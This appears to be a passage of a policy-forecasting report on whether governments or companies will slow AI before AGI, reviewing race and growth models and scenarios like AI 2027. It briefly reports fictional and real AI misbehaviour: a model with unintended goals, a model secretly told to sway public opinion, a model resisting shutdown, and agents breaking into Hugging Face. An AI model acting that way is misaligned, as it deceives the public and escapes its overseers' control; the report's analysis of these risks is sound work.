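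When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2 at full enmity (e = 1) and 0.4 at half (e = 0.5). Anthropic's current policy follows the same logic, since it would pause only if it had a significant lead.

These results depend on how much a team gains by skimping on safety, and the danger is greatest when a careless team can easily beat a more skilled one. If µ, which sets how much skill matters, is 2 instead of 1, two teams that don't know their own or each other's skill choose complete safety even at full enmity.

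The finding about knowledge is less certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice a lot of safety to win. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. The effect of laws that make AI companies disclose their internal models could therefore depend partly on how close the race is.

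### When a rival catches up

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one choice and then the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can also wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy nothing and keep learning. At level 3 the technology is completely safe.

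A state's penalty is 0 for winning the race and e for losing it, and a disaster gives both states a penalty of 1. As before, e is enmity, and it is below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. The probability of a disaster depends on K − C, the state's knowledge minus the capability of the version it deploys. A state runs the full risk if it deploys everything it can build, and a smaller risk if it stays a level below that.

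One might expect a close race to be the most dangerous kind. Stafford and colleagues find that this depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. Two examples, worked out from the model's equations with settings close to those in the paper, show how large the effect can be:

- **Low enmity (0.3).** The most powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, and the weaker version has a 5% chance. While one state is behind, both wait. Once they are level, both deploy the weaker version. The chance that the race ends in disaster is 4% when one state is behind and 9% when they are level.
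- **High enmity (0.9), with newer versions only slightly more powerful than old ones.** The laggard now gambles. In each attempt it accepts an 11% risk of disaster for a 3% chance of winning, because losing would be almost as bad as a disaster. The race has a 41% chance of ending in disaster while one state is behind, but only 7% once they are level, because the former laggard can now deploy an equally powerful version more safely.

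Safer technology can also weaken restraint. In the low-enmity example, if the most powerful version has an 18% chance of causing a disaster, the laggard waits, the leader deploys the weaker version, and the overall risk is 9%. If safety research then reduces the 18% to 16%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the overall risk rises to 17%. Further safety improvements do reduce the overall risk, because both states are already deploying their most powerful versions.

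Something similar could happen to the limits AI companies set on their own development. OpenAI's policy halts development only until safeguards are good enough, so progress in safety research can bring AGI forward.

The result about laggards depends on the assumption that waiting benefits a state by giving it a better understanding of the technology. Stafford and colleagues found broadly similar results when even the highest knowledge level carried some risk. When the model had several equilibria, they considered only the least dangerous one, so real states could do worse.

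States might escape the race by making a deal. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides prefer to keep the deal even though nobody enforces it. A forecaster who considers only the leader's willingness to stop would miss this way that AI progress could slow.

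### Safety as something richer societies buy

The growth models replace rival teams with a single planner who decides for the whole of society. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose result on the speed of technology appeared earlier, also ask how a planner would respond to growing danger. Technology, A, improves at a steady rate. The planner chooses x, the share of its potential that society uses, so consumption is A × x. The yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is

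δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β,

where δ₀ sets the overall level of danger. In their main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the technology then doubles the danger if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the danger by three quarters.

When a society is poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because extra consumption is worth a lot and the future the society might lose is worth less. As the society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner eventually starts to give up consumption for safety, and the danger peaks and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use for pollution, which in some countries rose with income and later fell.

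In this model, the danger falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature of utility, γ, is above 1. This curvature measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling a rich person's consumption adds as much wellbeing as doubling a poor person's. If γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much people consume.

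The simulation sets γ at 1.5 and can be read as starting in 1949. The risk of existential catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, when the planner first gives up some consumption. In the long run, each doubling of technology reduces x by about a third, so consumption grows by 0.8% a year while technology grows by 2%. The chance of surviving from today on is about 65%. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of progress would shorten the dangerous period and raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

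In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. They reason that the world already has dangerous technologies, so stopping growth isn't safe either.

Other economic models also predict that richer societies will put more weight on safety, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers this consistent with the data. But in a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how much their people consume. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lack of coordination could also stop society from getting the safety it wants. It adds that an AI in charge of the economy might fail to reduce the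 danger if its values had become fixed before anyone recognised the problem.

A further problem for AGI forecasts is that restraint in this model limits how much technology people use, but A grows at the same rate whatever the planner does. The planner's caution therefore resembles a rule on the use of AI more than a moratorium on training, and the model leaves out any effect of that caution on research funding.

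### How much risk is worth accepting

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose final version appeared in a journal in 2024, gives the planner a simpler choice of how long to run a powerful but dangerous AI. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ of human extinction. After T years the planner switches it off, and people keep the consumption they have reached. The best time to stop is when

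v(c) = g / δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose.

Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, g / δ is 10. This is above 6, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ:

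| Curvature of utility (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At γ = 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it, so even infinite wealth would add little. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g / δ falls to 5, and the planner never starts the AI, whichever of these values γ has. The planner starts it only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year.

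Here, too, lower risk encourages more risk-taking. At γ = 2, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% makes the planner run the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk of extinction rises from 4% to 5%.

Jones finds one major exception to the caution of people with γ of 2 or above. They might accept a large risk of extinction if AI also helped them live longer. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the lives at risk. Medical advances could therefore weaken support for restraint more than economic growth would.

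The inputs are very uncertain. Jones calls his two values for the yearly risk "completely made up", and the model's recommendation reverses depending on which is right. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than a factor of two.

The formula also shows why voters might disagree even if they accepted the same estimates. With γ = 2 and a risk of 1% a year, a person with average consumption would run the AI for 4.5 years. Someone who consumes half as much would run it for about 11 years, because they have more to gain from growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would not start it.

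This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. For a worker who expects AI to take her job, g is zero or negative, so any extinction risk is too high. An investor in chipmakers may expect far more than 10% a year. The politics of a slowdown could therefore depend as much on who benefits from AI as on how rich people are or how dangerous they think AI is.

### Waiting to learn about the harm

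Jones's planner knows the risk from the start, but in practice people learn how dangerous a technology is partly by using it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) includes this learning in a model of how a society should adopt a technology with large benefits and large possible harms. They find a case for adopting it slowly at first, while people are still learning. In Jones's summary, the best time to adopt can be later if some of the costs are irreversible.

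A simple example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a new technology brings benefits of 10 a year for ten years. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and everyone will know after one year whether it is. If it is, society will stop using it then.

| | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Damage of 30 that ends when use ends | 76 | 72 |
| Damage of 300 that continues afterwards | 22 | 72 |

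Waiting gives an 80% chance of nine years of benefits, which is worth 72 on average. If the damage ends when people stop using the technology, adopting it now is slightly better than waiting. If the damage continues, adopting now is still worth 22 on average, but waiting is much better. The example assumes that people will learn the truth even if they wait, perhaps from laboratory tests or a small trial. If they can learn it only by using the technology widely, waiting gains them nothing.

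This changes the expected shape of a trigger function. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner does nothing at first and becomes stricter as technology improves. A planner who is learning, by contrast, should be strictest at the beginning and relax if the technology proves safe. The hazard of a brake could then fall as AI improves, at least until an incident changes people's minds.

Governments have so far behaved more like the first planner. They let companies release powerful models before knowing much about the risks, and most proposals for strict rules followed evidence of harm. So forecasters should be cautious about assuming restraint will come early just because it would be wise.

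### Developers, users and regulators who adapt

People often copy what seems to work for others instead of calculating the best response. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists first used for competing animal behaviours, models this directly. If a share x of developers are careful, the standard equation for how that share changes is

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (payoff of being careful − payoff of being careless).

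Suppose being careful costs a developer 2 in lost sales, and a careless developer pays a fine of 5 if a regulator inspects it. When regulators inspect a share r of developers, a careful developer does better than a careless one by 5r − 2 on average, so carefulness spreads if r is above 40% and declines if r is below it. Suppose also that regulators increase inspections when more than 20% of developers are careless and reduce them when fewer are.

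Developers and regulators never settle on a fixed strategy. When carelessness is common, inspections increase until careful developers do better than careless ones. Carelessness then becomes rare, regulators turn to other problems, and developers start cutting corners again. Government action on AI could therefore rise and fall even without the two causes described earlier, changes in voters' opinions and delays in passing laws.

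Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI companies and their regulators. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* and explain why models built for other dangers don't transfer easily. With climate change, everyone shares the risk, and the difficulty is getting each country to contribute. With AI, the most successful developers gain a large advantage, and many of the worst harms may fall first on developers and their users. That gives a developer some selfish reason to be careful, which a country with high emissions largely lacks.

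Han and colleagues identify two main gaps in existing models. Most assume a winner-takes-all arms race, although free and commercial AI systems currently coexist and serve different customers. Companies can also cooperate, for example by sharing safety tests. Existing models also tend to neglect the people who buy and use AI. If hospitals and banks stop buying AI after a scandal, developers lose revenue even if no government acts, and the race may slow down.

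Whether it would is still an open question. The review gives no estimate and notes that researchers have rarely tried to measure the short- or long-term effects of proposed AI regulations. For now, this approach is more useful for choosing which feedbacks to include in a forecast than for estimating their strength.

### From a model of restraint to a forecast

None of these models can directly replace a trigger function. The models by Jones and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate what a planner *should* do, given certain values and beliefs. A planner acts as soon as stopping would do more good than harm, but a bill with the same merits can still fail in either chamber or be vetoed.

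Legislatures and towns also act for reasons that the planner in the growth models doesn't consider. A planner who cared only about consumption and extinction would have had little reason to pass the data centre restrictions of 2026. The models can therefore predict too little restraint as well as too much.

The race models come closer to describing behaviour, because each player in them pursues its own interests. But an equilibrium is the outcome if the players understand the game and respond sensibly, and officials may misjudge both the danger and their rivals.

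Few of the models give dates. Armstrong and colleagues' race has no time scale. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* play in periods of unspecified length. A state has a 25% chance of moving up a level each period, so it spends four periods on average at each level, which would be two years if a period lasted six months and four if it lasted a year. Jones measures T in years, but in his simple model all the growth and risk arrive at once, so T is better understood as how intensively people use AI than as a date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation runs in calendar years, but it models technology as a whole, growing at 2% a year, rather than AI specifically.

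The models are more useful for deciding which variables belong in a trigger function and whether each one raises or lowers the hazard. Consider the lead of the most advanced country over its nearest rival. The earlier exponential hazard depended only on capability, c. A forecaster can add the lead, L, measured in months:

h = 0.02 × exp(0.3c) × exp(k × (L − 6)).

At a lead of six months, the last factor is 1 and the hazard is the same as before. In the public-knowledge case of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a larger lead chooses more safety, so k is positive if countries behave the same way. Their model doesn't determine the size of k. With k set to 0.2 as an illustration and AGI five years away, the chance of a brake by then is 29% with a three-month lead, 47% with a six-month lead and 69% with a nine-month lead.

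Past data could not have settled the sign of k, because no country has yet imposed a moratorium on frontier models, whatever its lead. A forecaster without a model might even have guessed the opposite sign, reasoning that a country in a very close race would be more frightened and so more willing to agree to stop.

The gap's effect on restraint could have a different sign for the country that is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with moderate enmity holds back while the gap is wide and takes risks once it catches up, so a wider gap means more restraint. But a capable laggard with high enmity takes its biggest risks while it is behind, so a wider gap means less restraint. A forecaster predicting whether both countries will slow down therefore needs a separate term for each, and has to judge the level of enmity before choosing the sign of the laggard's term.

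## How written scenarios of AGI portray backlash

Some forecasters write about the politics of AGI as a story that follows companies and governments month by month. This means they have to decide what people object to, who responds and whether the response comes in time.

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A few days later, the blogger Yitz wrote *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (2025), which keeps most of its technical assumptions but changes the politics. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, describes an economic crisis caused by AI.

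| Scenario | What sets off the backlash | Who responds | Brake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Fear for jobs, then a leak in October 2027 | A committee of officials and company leaders | None, after a 6–4 vote | Superintelligence in December 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | The same committee | A slowdown, after a 6–4 vote | Superintelligence in April 2028 |
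| Yitz | Job fears, scandals and a chip shortage, by late 2026 | The president | A cap on the leading company's use of chips | No superhuman AI this decade, mainly because of the shortage |
| Citrini | Mass layoffs of office workers, by 2028 | Congress | None, only a debate over payments and taxes | The crisis continues |

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task.

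### The plot of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. By late 2026, AI has thrown the job market for junior programmers into turmoil. Many people fear their jobs will be next, and 10,000 of them protest in Washington, but the protest changes nothing. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides to keep its best model for its own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in the scenario's notes that, apart from some Chinese spies, only about 200 employees and 50 officials know what the model can do.

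In July, OpenBrain's American rivals ask for immediate regulation to slow the company down, but the president already supports it. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap AI remote worker that outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. Of the public, 25% approve of the company and 60% disapprove, a net rating of −35. By August the rating is close to −40. The White House knows the company is unpopular but is more afraid of losing to China. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, and points to the booming stock market.

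In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. The safety team wants to stop using it. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese project is only two months behind.

In AI 2027, a whistleblower gives a memo by OpenBrain's researchers to the New York Times in October. AI tops Gallup's poll on the country's most important problem for the first time, at 20%. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using its AI system Agent-4.

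Kokotajlo and Lifland add that Congress and the courts can't stop the company themselves, because they are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president.

In the scenario, unemployment rises by only one percentage point in the year before the leak, although AI now does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. If those remote jobs were a fifth of all jobs, AI would have taken 5% of American jobs, and four out of five of the affected workers would have found other work or left the labour force. That is optimistic for such a short period, so the scenario may understate the anger over jobs.

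### What decides between the two endings

The public is equally angry in both endings of AI 2027. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, which means two of its ten members vote differently. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment, but the same pressure comes before the vote to continue, so it can't explain the difference.

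Public opinion has more influence one step earlier, because the outcry over the leak helps create the committee. Without the leak, OpenBrain's leaders would probably have decided privately. The chance of a slowdown in this story therefore depends heavily on whether someone reveals the problem. If a leak had a 50% chance of coming in time, and the committee then had a 50% chance of choosing to slow down, the chance of a slowdown would be 25%, even with the public strongly against AI.

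The slowdown is also short. Superintelligence arrives about four months later than in the race ending. The backlash doesn't delay AGI by OpenBrain's definition, because the company had announced AGI three months before the leak. The safer model that replaces Agent-4 still makes algorithms improve 20 times as fast as human researchers could alone, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

The government then helps OpenBrain speed up again by severely restricting its rivals. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

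In March 2028, the public is still hostile to AI. OpenBrain's net approval is about −20, most voters want AI to stop, and every presidential candidate promises both to beat China and to stay safe. Two months later, the public gets access to a superhuman model that has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. A treaty with China follows, and the vice president, who had been far behind in the polls, wins the election.

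In the race ending, AI manages the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. Both endings therefore assume that very capable AI can persuade or compensate its opponents. If it couldn't, voters might stay angry longer, but their anger would still have come too late to prevent superintelligence.

### Would a president ignore the voters?

Leicht thinks *AI 2027* gets the president's incentives wrong, because if the president ignored job losses, rivals could win votes by opposing them. Leicht considers it extremely likely that the Trump administration, which had promised to protect jobs, would crack down on AI.

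In July of *AI 2027*, there is no mass unemployment yet for the president to ignore. He rejects appeals for regulation, but they come from OpenBrain's competitors, whose motives he has good reason to doubt. Leicht's objection applies better to November in the race ending, when China offers large concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but the president refuses because the United States is winning.

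Even then, a rival candidate would have little time. Superintelligence arrives five months after the remote worker's release and almost a year before the next national election. A state could act sooner, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the White House to help OpenBrain by overriding state laws. At this speed, Leicht could be wrong about the outcome even if he is right about what voters would reward.

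In its reply, the AI Futures Project agrees that backlash can slow AI development but expects most development to happen before the public sees the results. It thinks private demonstrations would satisfy investors for the year or so that AI takes to go from speeding up research to superintelligence. As evidence, it cites Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion although it had never made a product.

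This answers Leicht's point about money, but not his point about the president. Secrecy also can't explain the politics after July 2027, when anyone can hire OpenBrain's remote worker.

Other critics disagreed about whether the public in *AI 2027* is too calm or too hostile. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained expected more alarm about AI that can hack on its own. The group replied that much of this ability would stay secret, and that the results of Gallup's poll are hard to shift. Only 1% of Americans had recently named climate change as the most important problem, and the group expected 4% to name AI in 2027. This forecast fits the 20% in the story only if the 4% describes the months before the leak, in which case one newspaper article would increase the share fivefold within weeks.

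Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the public would not take even very advanced AI seriously and that AI companies would be more popular than OpenBrain is in the scenario. The group answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would fall as people lost their jobs. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms also calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

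### Shocks from outside, and an economic crisis

In Yitz's scenario, AI progress slows mainly because of events that have little to do with opposition to AI. A trade war leads to a depression in 2025, and many AI companies collapse. In late 2026, China invades Taiwan, and TSMC engineers destroy their factory to keep China from taking it. Replacing the factory will take more than four years.

AI progress is partly responsible for these shocks. China had always planned to invade, but it does so a year or two earlier because it is running short of the chips it needs to keep up with American AI. The president then limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself, partly because other industries need them and partly because many Americans have turned against AI. Without the war, that hostility might not have been enough to make him act. Earlier that year, the film industry had demanded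 federal action and got nothing, because technology companies were too well connected.

The cap also helps China, which has no such limit and takes the lead with a better model. Progress still slows in both countries because neither can get many new chips. A forecaster who attributed the whole slowdown to the president's order would greatly overestimate the effect of regulation.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a smaller shock would matter much. When another critic estimated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15–17%, the group replied that the computing power behind the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would make up a 17% loss in about six weeks. The shock in Yitz's story has a much larger effect because losing TSMC stops this growth for years.

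In Citrini's scenario, an economic crisis begins because AI works well. Companies replace office workers with it, and those workers spend less. Other companies lose sales, cut costs by buying more AI, and lay off more people. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and American shares have fallen 38% from their peak. Protesters blockade the offices of AI companies, while politicians argue about payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing.

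Citrini assumes far greater job losses than *AI 2027* but still no moratorium on training. This is plausible, since compensation would address lost income more directly than a moratorium would. The scenario also reverses one of Leicht's arguments, because in it economic damage makes companies buy more AI. It is weakest on investment, since developers need outside money and a 38% fall in share prices could slow AI more than anything Congress was debating.

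The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios in 2025. In one, AI research speeds itself up, and in another, technical progress levels off. In the others, a few companies gain great power, the leading states race each other, or governments cooperate to control AI. Having several scenarios makes it easier for officials to test a policy against different futures. Deliberate international restraint is central to only one of the five, but this doesn't mean it has a 20% chance of happening.

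### *AI 2027*'s account of 2026 and the real events

The AI Futures Project considered its forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, but it based this confidence on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, not on politics.

| | *AI 2027*'s version of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | Lost jobs | Data centres and their use of electricity and water |
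| Opposition | A protest of 10,000 people in Washington | Dozens of successful local ballot measures, and winning candidates who opposed data centres |
| Incidents | None serious enough to change policy | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| AI companies | None asks for limits until July 2027 | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace |
| Federal government | Quietly gives OpenBrain more defence work | Trump refused to slow AI, and six companies signed a voluntary accord |

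The scenario's predictions about the job market matched events most closely, since young workers in exposed occupations did fall behind their peers. Its biggest omission was local politics. The chapters on 2026 describe enormous data centres but don't mention local opposition to them or the midterm elections.

In the story, only firms that are losing the race want the government to slow it, but in September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described leading companies making similar requests. It also quoted a New York legislator who warned that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to achieve the opposite.

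Two real events resemble the fictional leak. Fortune's story about Mythos revealed a powerful model but no misbehaviour, and no government committee took control of Anthropic. The July breach of Hugging Face revealed serious misbehaviour and led to company pauses and a few bills. Neither involved evidence that a model was secretly working against its developer, so they are an imperfect test of the scenario. But they suggest that the White House might respond to a leak less decisively than it does in *AI 2027*.

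Events that year partly supported Leicht's objection. Candidates who attacked data centres won elections, as he would expect, but the president did not crack down. His main prediction remains untested because mass job losses haven't happened. Harms seems to have underestimated how seriously people would take AI, given the majorities that wanted companies to slow down.

*AI 2027* therefore predicted too little political conflict in 2026. Its prediction that the conflict would not affect development was more accurate, because the real delays were small. Yitz's scenario was less accurate about its main events, because the depression and the invasion of Taiwan had not happened by late November.

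### The newer scenarios

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can slow down partly because no American rival is close behind. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. If OpenBrain alone stopped, it would delay superintelligence by about a month at most. The scenario also explores what happens if Agent-4 resists a shutdown, in which case a committee's vote to slow down would no longer be enough.

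In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, which describes how it thinks governments should act. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Companies in several countries would then take perhaps a decade over work that might otherwise take a year, a slowdown many times longer than the one in *AI 2027*. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the plan a wish list rather than a prediction, so it is not evidence that the group now expects a long slowdown.

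### What a forecaster can learn from a story

Writing a scenario month by month helps expose problems of timing and motive, because the writer has to consider who would know about the danger and who would have the power to act. A forecaster might assign a 60% chance to "regulation after a warning shot" without considering either question. *AI 2027* shows one coherent way that intense public anger could come too late.

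The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, because it seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, it looked for the most likely route from the same point to a future in which humans stay in control. Because the group chose this second ending for its outcome, its inclusion doesn't show how likely it is, and readers shouldn't treat the two endings as equally likely.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that progress will be at least that fast. Many readers missed this. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, called the scenario a work of fiction. He reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that a White House adviser felt misled when the group moved its expected date back, although 2027 had never been the group's median.

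Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. A leak that leads to a slowdown is more likely than a leak in October that leads to a slowdown after a 6–4 vote, because the first description includes the second. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge the more detailed version to be more probable.

Forecasters can better estimate the probability of an outcome by running the same scenario many times. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and make their own decisions. If 10 of 25 such games ended in a slowdown, the underlying rate among similar players could plausibly be between 23% and 59%. Real presidents and executives may also behave differently from volunteers, who lose nothing if they stop AI development.

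Bets are another way to test political forecasts. The group has asked sceptics for conditional bets, for example on what else will happen if AI research speeds up dramatically in 2027 or 2028. A bet that Congress would pass a moratorium within six months of such a speed-up would test the political forecast separately from the technical one. Both sides would also have to name a probability, which neither Leicht nor *AI 2027* gives for a crackdown.

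## Whether brakes become likelier or weaker as AGI approaches

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee votes to slow AI development when public fear is at its height, but this delays superintelligence by only about four months. A forecaster who predicted the vote could still have misjudged the length of the delay by years.

A brake can become more likely while stopping a smaller share of progress, or the reverse. A 20% chance of a brake that stops all progress removes as much progress on average as an 80% chance of one that stops a quarter. But the first would cause a long delay in a few futures, whereas the second would cause a short delay in most of them.

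### Why the chance could rise or fall

The danger of AI should become clearer as systems improve. On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Genewein and colleagues think that even a credible near miss could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible. AI will also affect more voters' jobs, and some developers are already asking for limits.

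Dependence, secrecy and a lack of time, by contrast, tend to weaken the brakes. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up when AI progress does. They add that rapid progress could also spur politicians to act.

A brake can become more likely per year even as the chance that it comes before AGI falls. In the earlier model with AGI five years away, the hazard rises from 2% a year today to 30% a year when AGI is six months away. Over the same period, the chance that a brake will still come before AGI falls from 47% to 16%, because so little time is left. Someone who correctly sees pressure for a moratorium growing every month may therefore still need to lower their estimate of the chance that one will arrive in time.

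### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Peter Barnett, whose plan for a monitored ban on large training runs appeared earlier, asks whether governments could still enforce such a ban if they decided on it late. He describes four groups of developments, 15 in all, that would make enforcement harder, and rates how easily governments could reverse each development.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
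|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips that nobody can trace; new chips that nobody can trace | Ways to fool the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Cheaper training; new methods, including models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread across many small sites; failure to restrict research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
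| Politics | | Dependence and public support for AI; war or a world with more rival powers | Company influence; refusal of inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

Most of the political obstacles are easier to reverse than the technical ones. A new government can admit inspectors whom the old one refused, but nobody can withdraw an algorithm that thousands of people have read.

A ban becomes weaker as training takes less computing power, because inspectors can only find large groups of chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only 100, few enough to fit in a small room, after about six years at the slowest rate or less than two years at the fastest.

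The number of chips needed may fall more slowly at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that pretraining becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. At the lower rate, reducing the number of chips needed from 100,000 to 100 would take 17 years. A ban on large training runs could then stay effective for much longer than Barnett's figures suggest.

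The existence of a dangerous model is a bigger problem. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it, or a modified version of it, could do enormous harm or substantially help to build a model that would. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a government therefore has to monitor how people use chips as well as how they train new models, and it may have to watch very small sites.

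Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because its developer could not prove to a rival country that no copies remained. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the developer had released the model, thousands of people might already have copies.

A ban that began shortly before AGI would face the situation that Barnett considers hardest to control, because AI that can do nearly all mental work could help build dangerous successors, and models just below that level probably could too. In his analysis, eight of the other developments, including untraced chips and cheaper training, could directly lead to a catastrophically dangerous model.

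Barnett argues for early action because nobody knows where the points of no return are. No one can say how many untraced chips would be too many, or measure whether a model can start dangerous progress on its own. He wants governments to require chips that report their location, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and make companies report what their models can do. These steps would make it possible to stop AI development later without stopping it now.

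He gives no probability that governments will want a ban, or that they will lose the ability to enforce one by a given date. His argument supports forecasting that late brakes will be less effective, but it doesn't show how quickly their effectiveness will decline.

Barnett's argument may also understate how much late brakes could delay AGI. Barnett wants high confidence that nobody anywhere can train a dangerous model, which a few thousand smuggled chips could undermine. Delaying AGI requires less, because if governments halted the handful of companies at the frontier, a small secret project might need years to catch up. As Barnett acknowledges, governments frightened enough to stop their own companies would probably also work harder to stop everyone else's.

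### When AI progress speeds itself up

Governments would have even less time if AI began to accelerate its own development. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI systems keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or training chips.

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on the strength of the loop in which more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithmic efficiency by 1%. Under that assumption, the loop can sustain an acceleration only if a 1% improvement in efficiency raises research effort by more than 1%.

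The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many tests into one score. A 1% improvement in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. For that increase to add 1% to research effort, each full point must add about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by about 9%, so the loop was not yet strong enough to cause an acceleration. They base this on Anthropic staff who thought AI had made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also think each new point raises productivity more than the last, so they don't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

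If AI in the earlier model takes two and a half years to reach the halfway point to AGI and then progresses three times as fast, the second half takes 10 months instead of 30. If people react only to capability, this speedup lowers the chance of a brake before AGI from 47% to 25%. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

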